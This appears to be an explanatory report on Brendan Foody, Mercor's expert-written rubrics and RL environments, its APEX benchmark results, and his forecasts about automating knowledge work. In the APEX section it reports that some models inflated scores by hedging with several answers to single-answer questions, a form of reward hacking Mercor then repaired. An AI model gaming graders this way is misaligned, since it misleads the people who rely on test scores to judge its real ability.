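# Brendan Foody on AI and the automation of knowledge work

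## Foody, Mercor and his predictions about professional work

Brendan Foody is co-founder and co-chief executive of Mercor, a San Francisco company that pays lawyers, bankers, doctors, consultants and other professionals to write tests and training material for AI models. The laboratories that build the leading models buy this material, known in the industry as human data. Foody forecasts that AI will take over most of the tasks in knowledge work (paid work that consists mainly of handling information), and that people will increasingly earn their living by teaching and checking AI. He sees what the laboratories are ordering before most outsiders do, and he also has a large financial stake in the forecast.

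### From hiring out engineers to selling human data

Foody started Mercor in January 2023, at 19, with Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, two friends from his high-school debate team. The idea came from a hackathon in São Paulo. Matt Quinn, writing for Felicis, an investment firm that backs Mercor, recounts that the founders knew of talented engineers at the Indian Institutes of Technology who struggled to find jobs, and began to hire them out by the hour. The first client paid $500 a week for a developer, according to *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025). Mercor paid the developer about 70 percent of that and kept the rest. Foody skipped his second-year finals at Georgetown University and dropped out.

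Mercor built software that held 20-minute video interviews to choose engineers in bulk, and by February 2025 it had assessed 468,000 applicants, according to Contrary Research. This pool was also useful for producing AI training data. Feedbagel's *How AI Startups Like Mercor Are Capitalizing on the AI Data Boom* describes a request from Scale AI, a supplier of training data, for 1,200 software engineers. Over 2024 and 2025, Mercor moved from recruiting into training data.

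The laboratories' needs had changed in the meantime. In a mid-2026 talk, Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said that the market from 2020 onwards relied on crowdsourcing, with low-skilled annotators writing sample answers or picking the better of two answers from a model. Around 2024 the buyers turned to specialists. According to the feature *Feeding the machine*, they did so because the laboratories had used up the easily accessible data, and most recent improvement came from new training methods that work with small datasets, which experts in fields such as programming and finance make to order.

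Mercor has grown very fast since then. Its annualized revenue was $500 million in September 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), and passed $2 billion in June 2026. On 10 November 2026, Foody's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) announced a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation, double that of October 2025. Part of the money buys out employees' shares, and Riley's *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed how much is fresh capital. Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary companies as well as laboratories. In July it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds practice software for AI and that Foody had already backed. Lazarus's *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (2026) reported the purchase and a security breach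 at Mercor in March.

Mercor's reported revenue and the size of its workforce both need careful interpretation. The notes to a podcast interview, 20VC's *Mercor CEO on Why Application Layer Companies Have No Defensibility* (2026), list among its topics whether the stated revenue is really revenue or gross merchandise volume (GMV), which would count everything customers pay, including the part passed on to the experts. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. At Sequoia he put the network's output at 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, which is half an hour each if spread over five million people, or the full-time work of about 4,800. Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, reported that a company spokesperson gave the number of contractors hired in 2025 as 30,000. Five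 million is probably closer to the number of people who have signed up than to the number who work.

Forbes estimates that Foody and his co-founders each hold 21 percent of Mercor, a stake worth $4.2 billion at the new valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). He profits for as long as AI developers need human teachers. Mercor also has few customers. Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* traced its growth to the largest AI firms. If models learned law or banking without outside help, Mercor would lose its main product.

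### How an expert's rubric trains a model

An eval is a test of how well a model does a given kind of task. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a legal memo has no answer key, so Mercor has an expert write a rubric, a list of criteria by which a grader awards points one by one. The same rubric can measure a model or train it. The training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times and a program adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

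Foody's example at Sequoia came from corporate law. Lawyers from large firms such as Latham & Watkins reconstructed a project from their own practice, including its messages, emails and files. The model then had to work out the maximum liability of one oil company compared with another under a petroleum act. A hypothetical rubric for this task could award five points: one for citing the clause that caps liability, one for taking the ship's tonnage from the right file, two for noticing an email in which the company gave up the cap, and one for the correct total.

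1. The model makes a batch of attempts. Foody speaks of 100; four are enough to show the idea.
2. A grader, usually another model, applies the rubric to each. Say the four attempts earn 1, 2, 2 and 5 points, or 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 as shares of the total.
3. In one common form of RL, the training program subtracts the batch's average, here 0.5, from each score. That leaves −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5.
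4. The program changes the model's internal settings so that the steps in the fourth attempt become more likely and the steps in the other three less likely. Then it moves on to the next task.

The arithmetic also explains a rule of thumb that Foody gave the Sequoia audience: the best task is one that the model fails at first but gets right once or twice in sixteen tries. If all sixteen attempts fail completely, every score equals the average, so the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. An expert therefore has to know roughly where the model's ability ends and write tasks just beyond that point.

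A bad rubric does damage because the model learns whatever earns points. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns points without doing the job. Mercor checks for this by running ten attempts, scoring them, and having human reviewers and software examine whether the scores match what the task was meant to reward.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as files, spreadsheets and email, rather than only answering a question. It is trained in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace. In Sequoia Capital's transcript, Foody divides this environment into "worlds" (the documents and messages of a project), "apps" (working copies of programs such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365) and "tasks" (instructions, each with a rubric or another means of checking the result). A task that takes ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs $1,500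 before Mercor adds its margin. Prices range from $50 to $10,000 a task, and some laboratories buy 50,000 tasks a month.

Foody cited a training run on GLM 4.7, an openly available Chinese model, as proof that the method works. With 1,800 tasks and about $500,000 of computing, the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent, which is still low. The gain is large for the money, but the figure comes from the seller, and the training tasks were similar to those in the test. Foody reported that the gains carried over to other tests.

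### The predictions and their dates

Foody gives his fullest account of where this leads in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, on the podcast Conversations with Tyler. They recorded it on 16 October 2025, but it did not appear on the podcast's feed until 7 January 2026, so counting his "six to twelve months" from publication puts the deadline nearly three months too late. The table gives the date he spoke where it is known, and otherwise the date of publication.

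| Date | Prediction | Share of work | Time horizon | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | The next frontier is work that lasts several days and needs ten or more tools | None given | Two to three years, for the demand for evals that this creates | TBPN Digest |
| 16 October 2025 | Models are fast becoming able to automate much of what experts do, but will struggle with the rest | 50 to 75 percent | None; people will matter for the last 25 percent "for a very long time" | Conversations with Tyler |
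| 16 October 2025 | Models will be "enormously capable" at very long tasks with many tools | None given | Six to twelve months, so April to October 2026 | Conversations with Tyler |
| 16 October 2025 | The legal scholar Cass Sunstein will need perhaps a week to catch a model in a mistake | Single questions in law | Two or three years, so late 2027 to late 2028 | Conversations with Tyler |
| 16 October 2025 | Most high-end knowledge workers will be training models | A majority of those workers | Within five years, so by late 2030 | Conversations with Tyler |
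| 12 November 2025 | "We'll automate maybe two-thirds of knowledge work" | Two-thirds | None | Roytburg |
| 1 June 2026 | Organizations will spend more on running AI models than on staff | None given | Five years, so by mid-2031 | 20VC |
| Mid-2026 | Training will move to tasks of 100 or even 1,000 hours, and to work alongside simulated colleagues | None given | None | Sequoia Capital |
| 10 November 2026 | Every job in the economy will need its own agents | Every job, but not all of each job | None | Foody |

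Only two of these predictions include a figure for how much work AI will do, and neither has a date. The first figure is a share of what "humans and experts are able to do" and the second is a share of knowledge work, so they may not agree even though two-thirds lies between 50 and 75 percent. Foody did not specify for either whether he was counting tasks, hours or wages. Hours is the most likely reading, because when Mercor built APEX, its test of professional tasks, it asked experts how they divide their time and wrote tasks to match. Foody called time the best available proxy for economic value.

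The range is wide, and his "last 25 percent" fits only the upper end. An office where AI does three quarters of the work is very different from one where people still do half.

A remark from the Sequoia talk makes the two-thirds harder to reach than it sounds. Foody likes to ask people what portion of their tasks involves dealing with other people, and most answer 60 or 70 percent. By his estimate about 1 percent of evals measure anything of the kind. If those answers are roughly right, work that a person does alone makes up only 30 to 40 percent of tasks, and an agent that did all of it perfectly would still fall well short of two-thirds. The forecast therefore needs agents that can handle clients and colleagues, an ability that, on his own figures, the industry has barely begun to test. (It is an informal poll, and plenty of tasks that involve other people also have a solitary part.)

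The prediction about long tasks is the only one whose deadline has clearly passed. In October 2025 Foody had in mind jobs that would take a person 50 or 100 hours. In mid-2026 he told the Sequoia audience that agents mostly get no training on tasks over ten hours, and that the shift to longer ones was still to come. This suggests that the length of tasks grew more slowly than he had expected. The evidence is inconclusive, because a model can manage longer jobs than the ones it trained on, and because Foody didn't tie "enormously capable" to a score that anyone could check. He also qualified the claim in the original interview, where he said he thought it would be a long time before a model could be told to go away and build a startup for 90 days.

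Accountants could test the forecast about spending. Mercor already fits it, since Foody reports that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. But Mercor is an unusual example to generalize from, because most of the people who do its work are contractors, not employees. According to its website, it was paying them about $2 million a day when Angelo wrote in January 2026.

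### Law

Foody has said more about law than about any other profession that Mercor tests, and it is the only one for which he has given any estimate in years. Cowen asked him when the best models would be able to answer any question posed by Sunstein, who had advised Mercor on APEX. Foody replied that in law "it's going to be a long time". Much of the knowledge of how to handle a legal problem exists only in experts' heads. A model can learn this knowledge if it appears on the web or if a lawyer writes it down for training. Otherwise, he argued, the model will inevitably struggle.

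Foody gave a much shorter estimate for an easier standard, saying that within about two or three years Sunstein might have to probe for a week to find a mistake, at least when each exchange is a single question and answer. Cowen guessed six months. He thought Sunstein could still induce an error with a thousand questions, but that in less than a year a model might answer fifty without one. Foody answered "maybe" and added that it depends on how tightly one defines an error.

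The two men were closer than their dates suggest, because they had different tests in mind. If a model errs on a fraction *p* of questions, its chance of answering *n* of them correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an even chance of answering fifty questions correctly, *p* can be as high as 1.4 percent. For a thousand, it has to be about 0.07 percent, twenty times lower. Sunstein would also choose questions about the areas of law that he knows best and that nobody has written up, rather than ask at random, which is why Foody expected him to hold out longer.

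While discussing poetry, Cowen raised a deeper problem that also applies to law. Kant held, in Cowen's paraphrase, that taste is what no rubric can capture. If legal skill is largely taste, Mercor's rubrics would seem to miss what makes law hard. Foody answered that experts can also provide other kinds of data, such as by repeatedly choosing the better of two responses until the model learns their preferences. That is a fair reply, but those choices show only which answer a good lawyer prefers, while a rubric is meant to spell out why.

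Even so, Foody counted first drafts among the work that AI was already changing in October 2025. A senior lawyer reads a first draft anyway, so a mistake in it wastes some time but does little other harm.

### Medicine

Foody told Cowen that medicine "can't have a 30 percent failure rate" and needs something near perfection, comparing it to driverless cars. He was commenting on the 64 percent that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored on APEX. That score is the average share of rubric criteria met, not the share of patients treated correctly. An answer that meets 70 percent of the criteria may be safe, or it may fail to mention a fatal drug interaction. Foody did not say what threshold a model would have to meet to be good enough, or in what year one would meet it.

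Foody is more relaxed in his own use of AI. In some cases, he already trusted ChatGPT more than a particular expert for a very quick medical opinion. A patient who wants a first opinion can tolerate a higher error rate than a hospital could accept from a system that acts alone, and "automating medicine" could mean giving first opinions or acting alone.

### Consulting and finance

Foody said AI was already affecting consulting analyses as well as first legal drafts, but he cited no measurements of consulting firms. Mercor itself claimed only, at the time, that a consultant might finish a competitor analysis more easily with an initial draft from an AI. Mercor's survey of former McKinsey, Bain and BCG consultants also asked about activities such as client meetings, which a written test does not measure.

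Every couple of weeks, an investment banker goes through a company's confidential files for a new client and produces much the same kind of analysis. Foody expects the job to shift to teaching a model to do this work once, in the banker's own specialty, and then reusing the model, as a software company writes a program once and sells it many times. He gave no date for banking.

Foody said in October 2025 that one reason banks do not train the models themselves is that there is an argument that Goldman Sachs "doesn't love the idea" of models that can automate its "value chain", the activities from which it makes its money. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports the rest of his reasoning, which is that the laboratories' customers will not hand over the data for such models, so the laboratories hire those companies' former employees, who know how the work is done.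 Mercor pays them up to $200 an hour. On this account, the obstacle to automating finance is partly commercial, and hiring former bankers gets around some of it. But Foody wrote a year later that an agent also needs to know how a specific company works, including its systems, policies and quality bar, and that without this it "fails in production". A former employee can supply only some of that knowledge, and it goes out of date.

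### Software

Foody expects other professional work to take on the economics of software, which costs a lot to build once and little to use afterwards. Software also has an advantage in training AI, because programmers can write unit tests, small programs that automatically check whether code works. He named code as one of the rare fields in which models can sometimes write useful training tasks without a human expert. By his logic, software work should be automated faster than legal work, but he has published no estimate of how much of it will be automated or when. He believes that as software gets cheaper, demand for it will grow so much that the world will employ more programmers, but that employment in accounting and customer support may not grow in the same way.

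## How well AI does professional tasks on Mercor's tests

Foody's main evidence for his forecast is the AI Productivity Index (APEX), a group of tests that Mercor builds and describes in papers he co-authors. In January 2026, the best AI agent passed about a quarter of the tasks in the version that simulates office work. By November, the best agent passed 84 percent of a revised set of tasks that were specified more clearly. Most of those tasks take a professional only an hour or two, so the scores are a better measure of how well AI does parts of a job than of how well it does the whole job.

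### Written answers and two ways to score them

Foody complained on Conversations with Tyler that AI researchers had fixated on academic exams, such as Olympiad mathematics, unrelated to what customers wanted. Mercor therefore had professionals write tasks and rubrics that reflect how they divide their working time. The model being tested receives the instructions and documents together and replies once, and a second model grades the reply.

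The first version of Mercor's AI Productivity Index, in September 2025, had 200 tasks for investment bankers, consultants, corporate lawyers and primary care doctors. GPT-5 had the highest score, 64.2 percent. Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) doubled the number of tasks to 400 in *The AI Productivity Index*. GPT-5 still led, with 67.0 percent overall and 77.9 percent in law. Experts estimated that the average task would take a professional 2.7 hours.

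These percentages are mean scores, the average share of rubric criteria a model meets. A client usually cares more about Pass@1, the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion at the first attempt. One banking task that Bencheck and colleagues published asks what a private equity firm would earn from buying a European wholesaler and selling it in either of two years. The rubric has ten criteria, one for each figure in the answer. Suppose a model gets each figure right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. On tasks like this, its mean score would be 95 percent, but its Pass@1 would be only about 60 percent, because the chance of getting all ten figures right is 0.95¹⁰.

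Real errors aren't independent. The instructions for this task raise payroll growth from 5 to 7 percent a year, and a model that overlooks the change will probably get most of the ten figures wrong. With a mean score of 95 percent, Pass@1 would be 95 percent if every failed attempt got all ten figures wrong, but only 50 percent if no attempt got more than one wrong. The mean score alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a professional could use the work as it stands.

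### Simulated projects and the intern

Lawyers and bankers rarely get all the relevant documents in one bundle, and Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *APEX-Agents*. They gave teams of professionals an invented project and five to ten days to carry it out, with one person playing the client. The teams produced emails, spreadsheets and slides, with an average of 166 files per project. The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, split equally between investment banking, consulting and corporate law. An agent had to do these tasks inside the 33 simulated projects, using nine applications and no web search.

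In a law task quoted by TechCrunch, a company has sent records containing personal data from Europe to an American vendor during a system failure. The agent must decide whether the company can reasonably treat this as consistent with Article 49 of the EU's data protection rules. The answer is yes, but to reach it the agent has to find and combine the company's own policies and the law.

The rubrics average four criteria, all of them essential, so the researchers ranked the agents by Pass@1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 24.0 percent, statistically level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 23.0 percent. Gemini's mean score was 39.5 percent. Even the best agents scored zero on at least 40 percent of their runs. Results also varied between attempts. Over eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0 percent of tasks, but no agent succeeded all eight times on more than 13.4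 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also served as the judge. Its grades matched those of human experts on 98.5 percent of 747 sampled criteria, and Vidgen and colleagues found no sign that it favored itself.

Foody told TechCrunch that an agent was "like an intern that gets it right a quarter of the time", up from 5 or 10 percent a year earlier. He attributed most of the failures to information being scattered across several places. The comparison is loose because an unsure intern can ask for help, while the test's instructions forbade the agents to seek help or clarification. The agents might have done better with a supervisor. But if only one memo in four is right, the supervisor has to check all of them. An MIT study that Fortune (2026) covered in April also compared AI to an intern, but its complaint was about quality rather than correctness, describing a "disenchanted" intern who does the minimum.

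### From 24 to 84 percent

The best Pass@1 on APEX-Agents had reached 30 percent by February, when Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the test for the research group Epoch AI. Gemini 3.5 Flash later raised it to 49.6 percent, according to Mercor's *Model releases*. In July, Mercor's researchers noticed that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. This worked because the rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response.

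In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired the test by cutting it to 240 tasks, 80 per profession, and adding missing details to the files so that every task had one correct answer. They also told the models not to hedge and replaced the judge with one that gives hedged answers zero. The new judge lowers some scores and the clearer tasks raise others, but the changes raised scores overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised test in September with 68.6 percent.

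The difference between January's 24.0 percent and November's 84.2 percent therefore reflects changes to the test as well as the models' progress. Comparisons within one version are safer. The best score roughly doubled on the original version, though hedging may account for part of that increase. On the revised version, it rose by about 16 points in two months.

The table shows the best results in November 2026 from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, with the metrics from its *Benchmarking methodology*. Mercor uses both metrics for APEX-Agents, and its *APEX newsletter* labels the overall APEX-Agents scores as Pass@1.

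| Test | Work covered | Tasks | Metric | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Projects in banking, consulting and law | 240 | Pass@1 | 84.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 200 | Pass@1 | 67.6% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| APEX-Accounting | Monthly bookkeeping | 100 | Mean score | 71.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| APEX-1 (the original APEX, extended) | Written answers in banking, consulting, law and medicine | 400 | Mean score | 81.1% | Gemini 4 Argon |
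| Harvey LAB | Legal documents | 1,749 | Pass@1 | 27.4% | Gemini 4 Argon |

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists the best APEX-Agents scores by profession as 67.9 percent in law, 67.3 in consulting and 55.7 in banking. These scores are probably older than those in the table, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lead the profession rankings, which include no Gemini 4 model. Mercor doesn't label the metric for these three scores, so they can't be compared with the overall 84.2 percent.

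The best agents do much worse on Harvey LAB, another legal test, which Mercor runs with the legal software company Harvey. It grades finished memos and marked-up contracts in 24 areas of practice, and the best model completes barely a quarter of the tasks. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 4 Carbon must have passed more than half of the law tasks to reach 84.2 percent overall, even if it passed every task in banking and consulting. Most of those law tasks need only a short written reply, and Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports that 10 of the 80 require a file. Agents can evidently find the right answer in many documents much more often than they can produce a document that meets every requirement.

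The models are also less consistent than the headline figures suggest. In September the most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 56.3 percent of the revised tasks on all four attempts. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes retrieve the client's preferences from old messages on one attempt and not look for them on the next.

Training may explain part of the rise. Mercor sells AI laboratories more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts who write its tests. A model that has practiced on similar tasks will probably do better on APEX than on an equally difficult but unfamiliar job. Foody sees this as the purpose of a test, and told Cowen that it is "amazing" how fast researchers can improve a model once they have something to measure. The scores are therefore good evidence that training works, but weaker evidence of how models would do on work that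 nobody has turned into a test.

Progress on the original APEX looks slower. In October 2025 Foody said scores had risen 25 to 30 percent over the previous year, apparently meaning percentage points, and acknowledged that this pace would be hard to sustain. The best score has since risen from 67.0 to 81.1 percent, about 14 points in a year.

### Software and accounting

Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* describes two kinds of task in APEX-SWE, integration and observability. In integration tasks, the model connects several services into a working system. In observability tasks, it uses data produced by running software to find and repair a fault. Automatic tests and a rubric both check the result. The best score is 67.6 percent, which is lower than the best score for office projects, although Foody's reasoning suggests that software should be easier to automate. The two tests differ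 in difficulty, so this isn't strong evidence against him.

A model's mean score can overstate how many tasks it completes, most clearly in accounting. For *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) created ten imaginary companies and had models do their month-end work of reconciling accounts, posting transactions and explaining variances. In July, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4 percent of the criteria but completed only 9.5 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. No model completed more than 2.6 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts.

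These figures also give a rough measure of how much errors cluster. The median task has ten criteria. If Fable 5 met each one independently 56.4 percent of the time, it would meet all ten about 0.3 percent of the time. Its actual rate of completing tasks was about thirty times higher, partly because mistakes occur together and partly because some tasks are easier or have shorter rubrics.

The models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. In one case, Fable 5 mistook a program director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. An accountant would worry about this error no matter how many other criteria the answer met.

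For the test, the researchers kept the companies on which three leading models did worst, so ordinary bookkeeping is probably easier. But they removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for missing information, a skill accountants use constantly. The best mean score has since risen to 71.5 percent, on a smaller set of 100 tasks. Models still "fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try", according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

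### The forecast about long tasks

Foody predicted that by October 2026 models would be enormously capable at very long tasks with many tools. His forecast has held up well on tools. APEX-Agents gives an agent at least 63 tools, and by September 2026 the best model completed over two thirds of the revised tasks.

The part about length is much harder to believe. When independent experts did 96 of the original APEX-Agents tasks from scratch, they averaged 1.37 hours per task, far less than the 50 or 100 hours Foody had in mind. A high score on those tasks can't show whether an agent could keep a project on track for two weeks.

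The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, comes closer to real work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Brand and Burnham report that the projects took 29 hours on average and cost about $600. Most involve design, video, audio or other multimedia work. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. According to Tech Brew (2025), the index's makers wanted real jobs because synthetic tasks are mostly designed to challenge models on particular abilities.

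The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both available before Foody's deadline at the end of October, scored about 21 percent. That is a very large gain in a year, on work that Mercor didn't design. Some of the gain came from better test conditions, since the first agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the software they needed. The 41.3 percent is Anthropic's figure for its own model.

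On this evidence, Foody was right about the direction of progress and about tool use, but too early about long tasks. Agents still failed about four in five of these projects at the end of the year he had given, so "enormously capable" describes them poorly. The index also leaves out customer service, project management and other work that requires live contact with people, which United Nations University describes as even harder to automate.

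### Whether a test can stand for a job

In the same interview, Cowen objected that a model might beat him on a test, and might even write better podcast questions, but he could switch between tasks and combine them. He said the best model was "basically at zero" at that, so perhaps its economic value was still zero too. Foody replied that models could not yet sustain long tasks or use several tools together, but that both abilities were coming very soon.

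His answer covers only part of the objection. In APEX-Agents, someone else has already decided what needs doing and written it down. A consultant also has to notice when a client's email changes the question, then drop one analysis and start another. Failures also compound across tasks. If an agent completes 84.2 percent of tasks and a job requires five in a row, it completes all five about 42 percent of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody checks the work in between. Still, Cowen's "zero" goes too far, because an agent's work on individual tasks has value when a person assigns them and combines the results.

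This is roughly what Brand and Burnham expect. They reviewed APEX-Agents along with the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one result, without the back-and-forth people use to work out what a client wants. High scores would therefore mean that professionals delegate more and spend more of their time planning and checking, not that AI could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham also thought that clumsy software around the models might be holding the scores down.

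Foody told TechCrunch that the test is "very reflective of the real work that these people do", but its tasks cover only part of that work. The 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers whom Vidgen and colleagues questioned for Mercor's own survey spend 47 percent of their time on the core activities that the tasks imitate, just below Foody's range of 50 to 75 percent. Even these core activities include seeing clients and giving presentations. Meetings and other communication take up 28 percent of the respondents' time, and administration and learning take up most of the rest.

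There is much less evidence outside these professions. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests to the US government's list of 18,797 work tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five test questions corresponded to it, and only 924 tasks qualified. Mercor concluded that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. For example, the tests cover lawyers' work heavily but include very little of what legal secretaries and court clerks do.

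The 90 percent figure overstates the gap in test coverage for Foody's purposes. It includes physical work, about which he makes no forecast, and Mercor warns that an incomplete list of tests makes coverage look lower than it is. Mercor also left out tests that models already pass easily. Foody's general response to missing tests is to have experts write more of them, a service his company sells. But nobody can yet check a claim about two-thirds of all knowledge work against test scores, because the evidence is concentrated in a few well-paid professions.

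Forecasters with no stake in Mercor give much later dates for a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate predictions, chose 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's jump in scores, and might choose earlier dates now. These dates are compatible with Foody's forecast that the last quarter of expert work will need people for a very long time, because an AI that beats top professionals in every such occupation would have to do that last quarter as well.

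## Whether professionals will become teachers of AI

Foody thinks the last quarter of expert work will need people for a very long time, and that many of them will do it by teaching AI. On Conversations with Tyler, he said he "would not be surprised" if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. He later said five to ten years and attributed that estimate to researchers. Demand for these teachers is growing, but so far it amounts to several thousand full-time jobs, and much of it is irregular contract work. By Foody's own reasoning, once someone has taught AI a task well, nobody has to teach it again.

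### Doing a task once

Foody would have bankers teach a model their standard analysis instead of repeating it, and his plan extends to most knowledge work. A customer support representative who now answers similar tickets all day would instead look for a mistake an agent makes and build an RL environment around it, so the agent can handle every later ticket of that kind. Foody justifies paying a poet $150 an hour in the same way, arguing that what the poet teaches reaches billions of users.

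Foody sees teaching AI as a new category of job, open to people with no training in AI. He told Cowen that they "just need to know about the thing" well enough to find where the model goes wrong and set criteria for judging it. Some would teach as part of their ordinary jobs and others through Mercor. He didn't say how much of a person's job must be teaching for it to count, so a lawyer who corrects an agent every Friday afternoon might qualify.

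Foody uses Mercor's own staff as an example. In *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* (2026), he wrote that its support representatives now update the documentation and evals that train an agent, instead of answering hundreds of similar tickets themselves. The fraud team builds evals that teach an agent to help spot people cheating in interviews. He didn't say how large either team was before or after the change, or how many hours they spend on teaching. He wrote that support staff now have time for "higher-value tasks", which suggests that teaching isn't their whole job even at Mercor.

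### The last quarter of expert work

Foody expects the teaching to last mainly because, as he said of law, experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they have not written down, so somebody has to teach it. He added in March 2026 that work is extremely varied, with more than 800 occupations in the United States and dozens of core workflows in each. The same job also has different requirements at different companies. He compared today's models to talented new graduates, who fail without onboarding.

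Foody also expects that as models master short tasks, experts will have to find the models' mistakes in work that lasts 100 hours or 100 days. He told Cowen that this would become the main bottleneck to improvement. In November 2026, he wrote that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable.

On Foody's account, recording people at work would not be enough. He distinguishes material that a model reads from material that measures success, such as a rubric, and considers the measures more valuable. A recording of a lawyer revising a contract shows every change she made, but not which changes mattered. Meta is collecting recordings anyway. In Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* (2026), the former consultant Paul Millerd describes a leaked memo about tracking employees' mouse movements and clicks to improve Meta's models. If such recordings were enough,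 professionals would train AI just by doing their jobs, and few would have to become teachers.

The blog Wyclif's Dust gives some support to the idea that experts must teach AI tacit knowledge one setting at a time. It raises the question of whether a good lawyer's unwritten skills would help an AI with medicine, or whether a Leeds town planner's would help it with planning in Bristol. According to the blog, AI can be expected to transfer such skills poorly because people do.

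In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, the research organization Forethought accepts that data shortages will slow AI down, but not for long. It expects the delay to come mostly in the early stages of a period in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. After that, it expects AI to automate most economic work quickly. So even if teaching AI is the bottleneck, as Foody argues, careers in teaching it could be short.

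Foody wrote that for decades there will be some tasks that people can do and models can't. This claim is narrower than his forecast about jobs, because it could easily be true even if only a small minority of professionals work on those tasks.

### How much there is to teach

The do-it-once argument requires a steady supply of new tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose an office has 100 recurring tasks that take 10 hours a month each, or 1,000 hours in all. Teaching an agent one task takes 200 hours, and afterwards the task needs half an hour of checking a month. Once the agent has learned all 100 tasks, checking takes 50 hours a month and the other 950 are free. To fill those hours with teaching, the staff need 4.75 new tasks a month. That is 285 over five years, nearly three times as many as the office had at the start.

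Foody could reply that work changes and the office will have to teach its old tasks again. To keep everyone busy that way, it would have to reteach each task about every 21 months (20,000 hours of teaching divided by 950 hours a month). But an agent that takes over a task saves 9.5 hours a month, or about 200 hours over 21 months, which is as long as the teaching took. An office that retaught its tasks that often would save no labor. The forecast therefore depends on a steady supply of work that somebody wants done and models can't yet do. Cheaper analysis may lead clients to ask for more of it, which could provide some of that supply.

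Sharing an agent makes teaching it more worthwhile but reduces the number of teachers needed. If ten identical offices share one agent, they recover the 200 hours in about two months, but they now need 47 or 48 new tasks a month between them to keep all their staff teaching. Likewise, a poet's lesson that reaches billions of users can justify a high hourly rate, but the world needs very few poets to give it.

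Teaching general professional skills probably can't occupy a majority of high-end professionals. If each of the 18,797 work tasks on the US government's list took 200 hours to teach, an invented figure, the total would be 3.8 million hours, or less than five months of work at Mercor's rate in the second quarter of 2026. If every task came in a hundred variants, the work would occupy about 36,000 full-time teachers for five years, while the United States has more than a million lawyers alone. For most high-end professionals to spend their days teaching, most of the lessons would have to be specific to one company, and those lessons take the longest to pay for themselves.

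### The workforce so far

Few of the five million experts in Mercor's network are working at any one time. Josh Dzieza reported in The Verge in 2026 that, by Mercor's own count, around 30,000 people work on its platform each week, which is less than 1% of the network.

Mercor logged 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, an average of about six and a half hours a week for each of 30,000 people. It was paying contractors $2 million a day, or about $24,000 a year each. These are rough averages from figures a few months apart, but the work looks more like a second income than a profession. Business Report's *How today's AI trainers could be tomorrow's displaced workers*, a summary of a Bloomberg article, also describes it as lucrative side income.

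Millerd added about 3,000 engineers at Meta to Mercor's contractors, whose hours are equivalent to those of about 4,800 full-time workers. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose report he quotes, Meta assigned these engineers, including 70 percent of its new graduates, to make RL tasks and environments full-time in late May. They are better evidence for Foody's forecast than Mercor's contractors are, because their employer made teaching models their regular job. Even so, Millerd's total for the two companies was only "close to 10,000 people".

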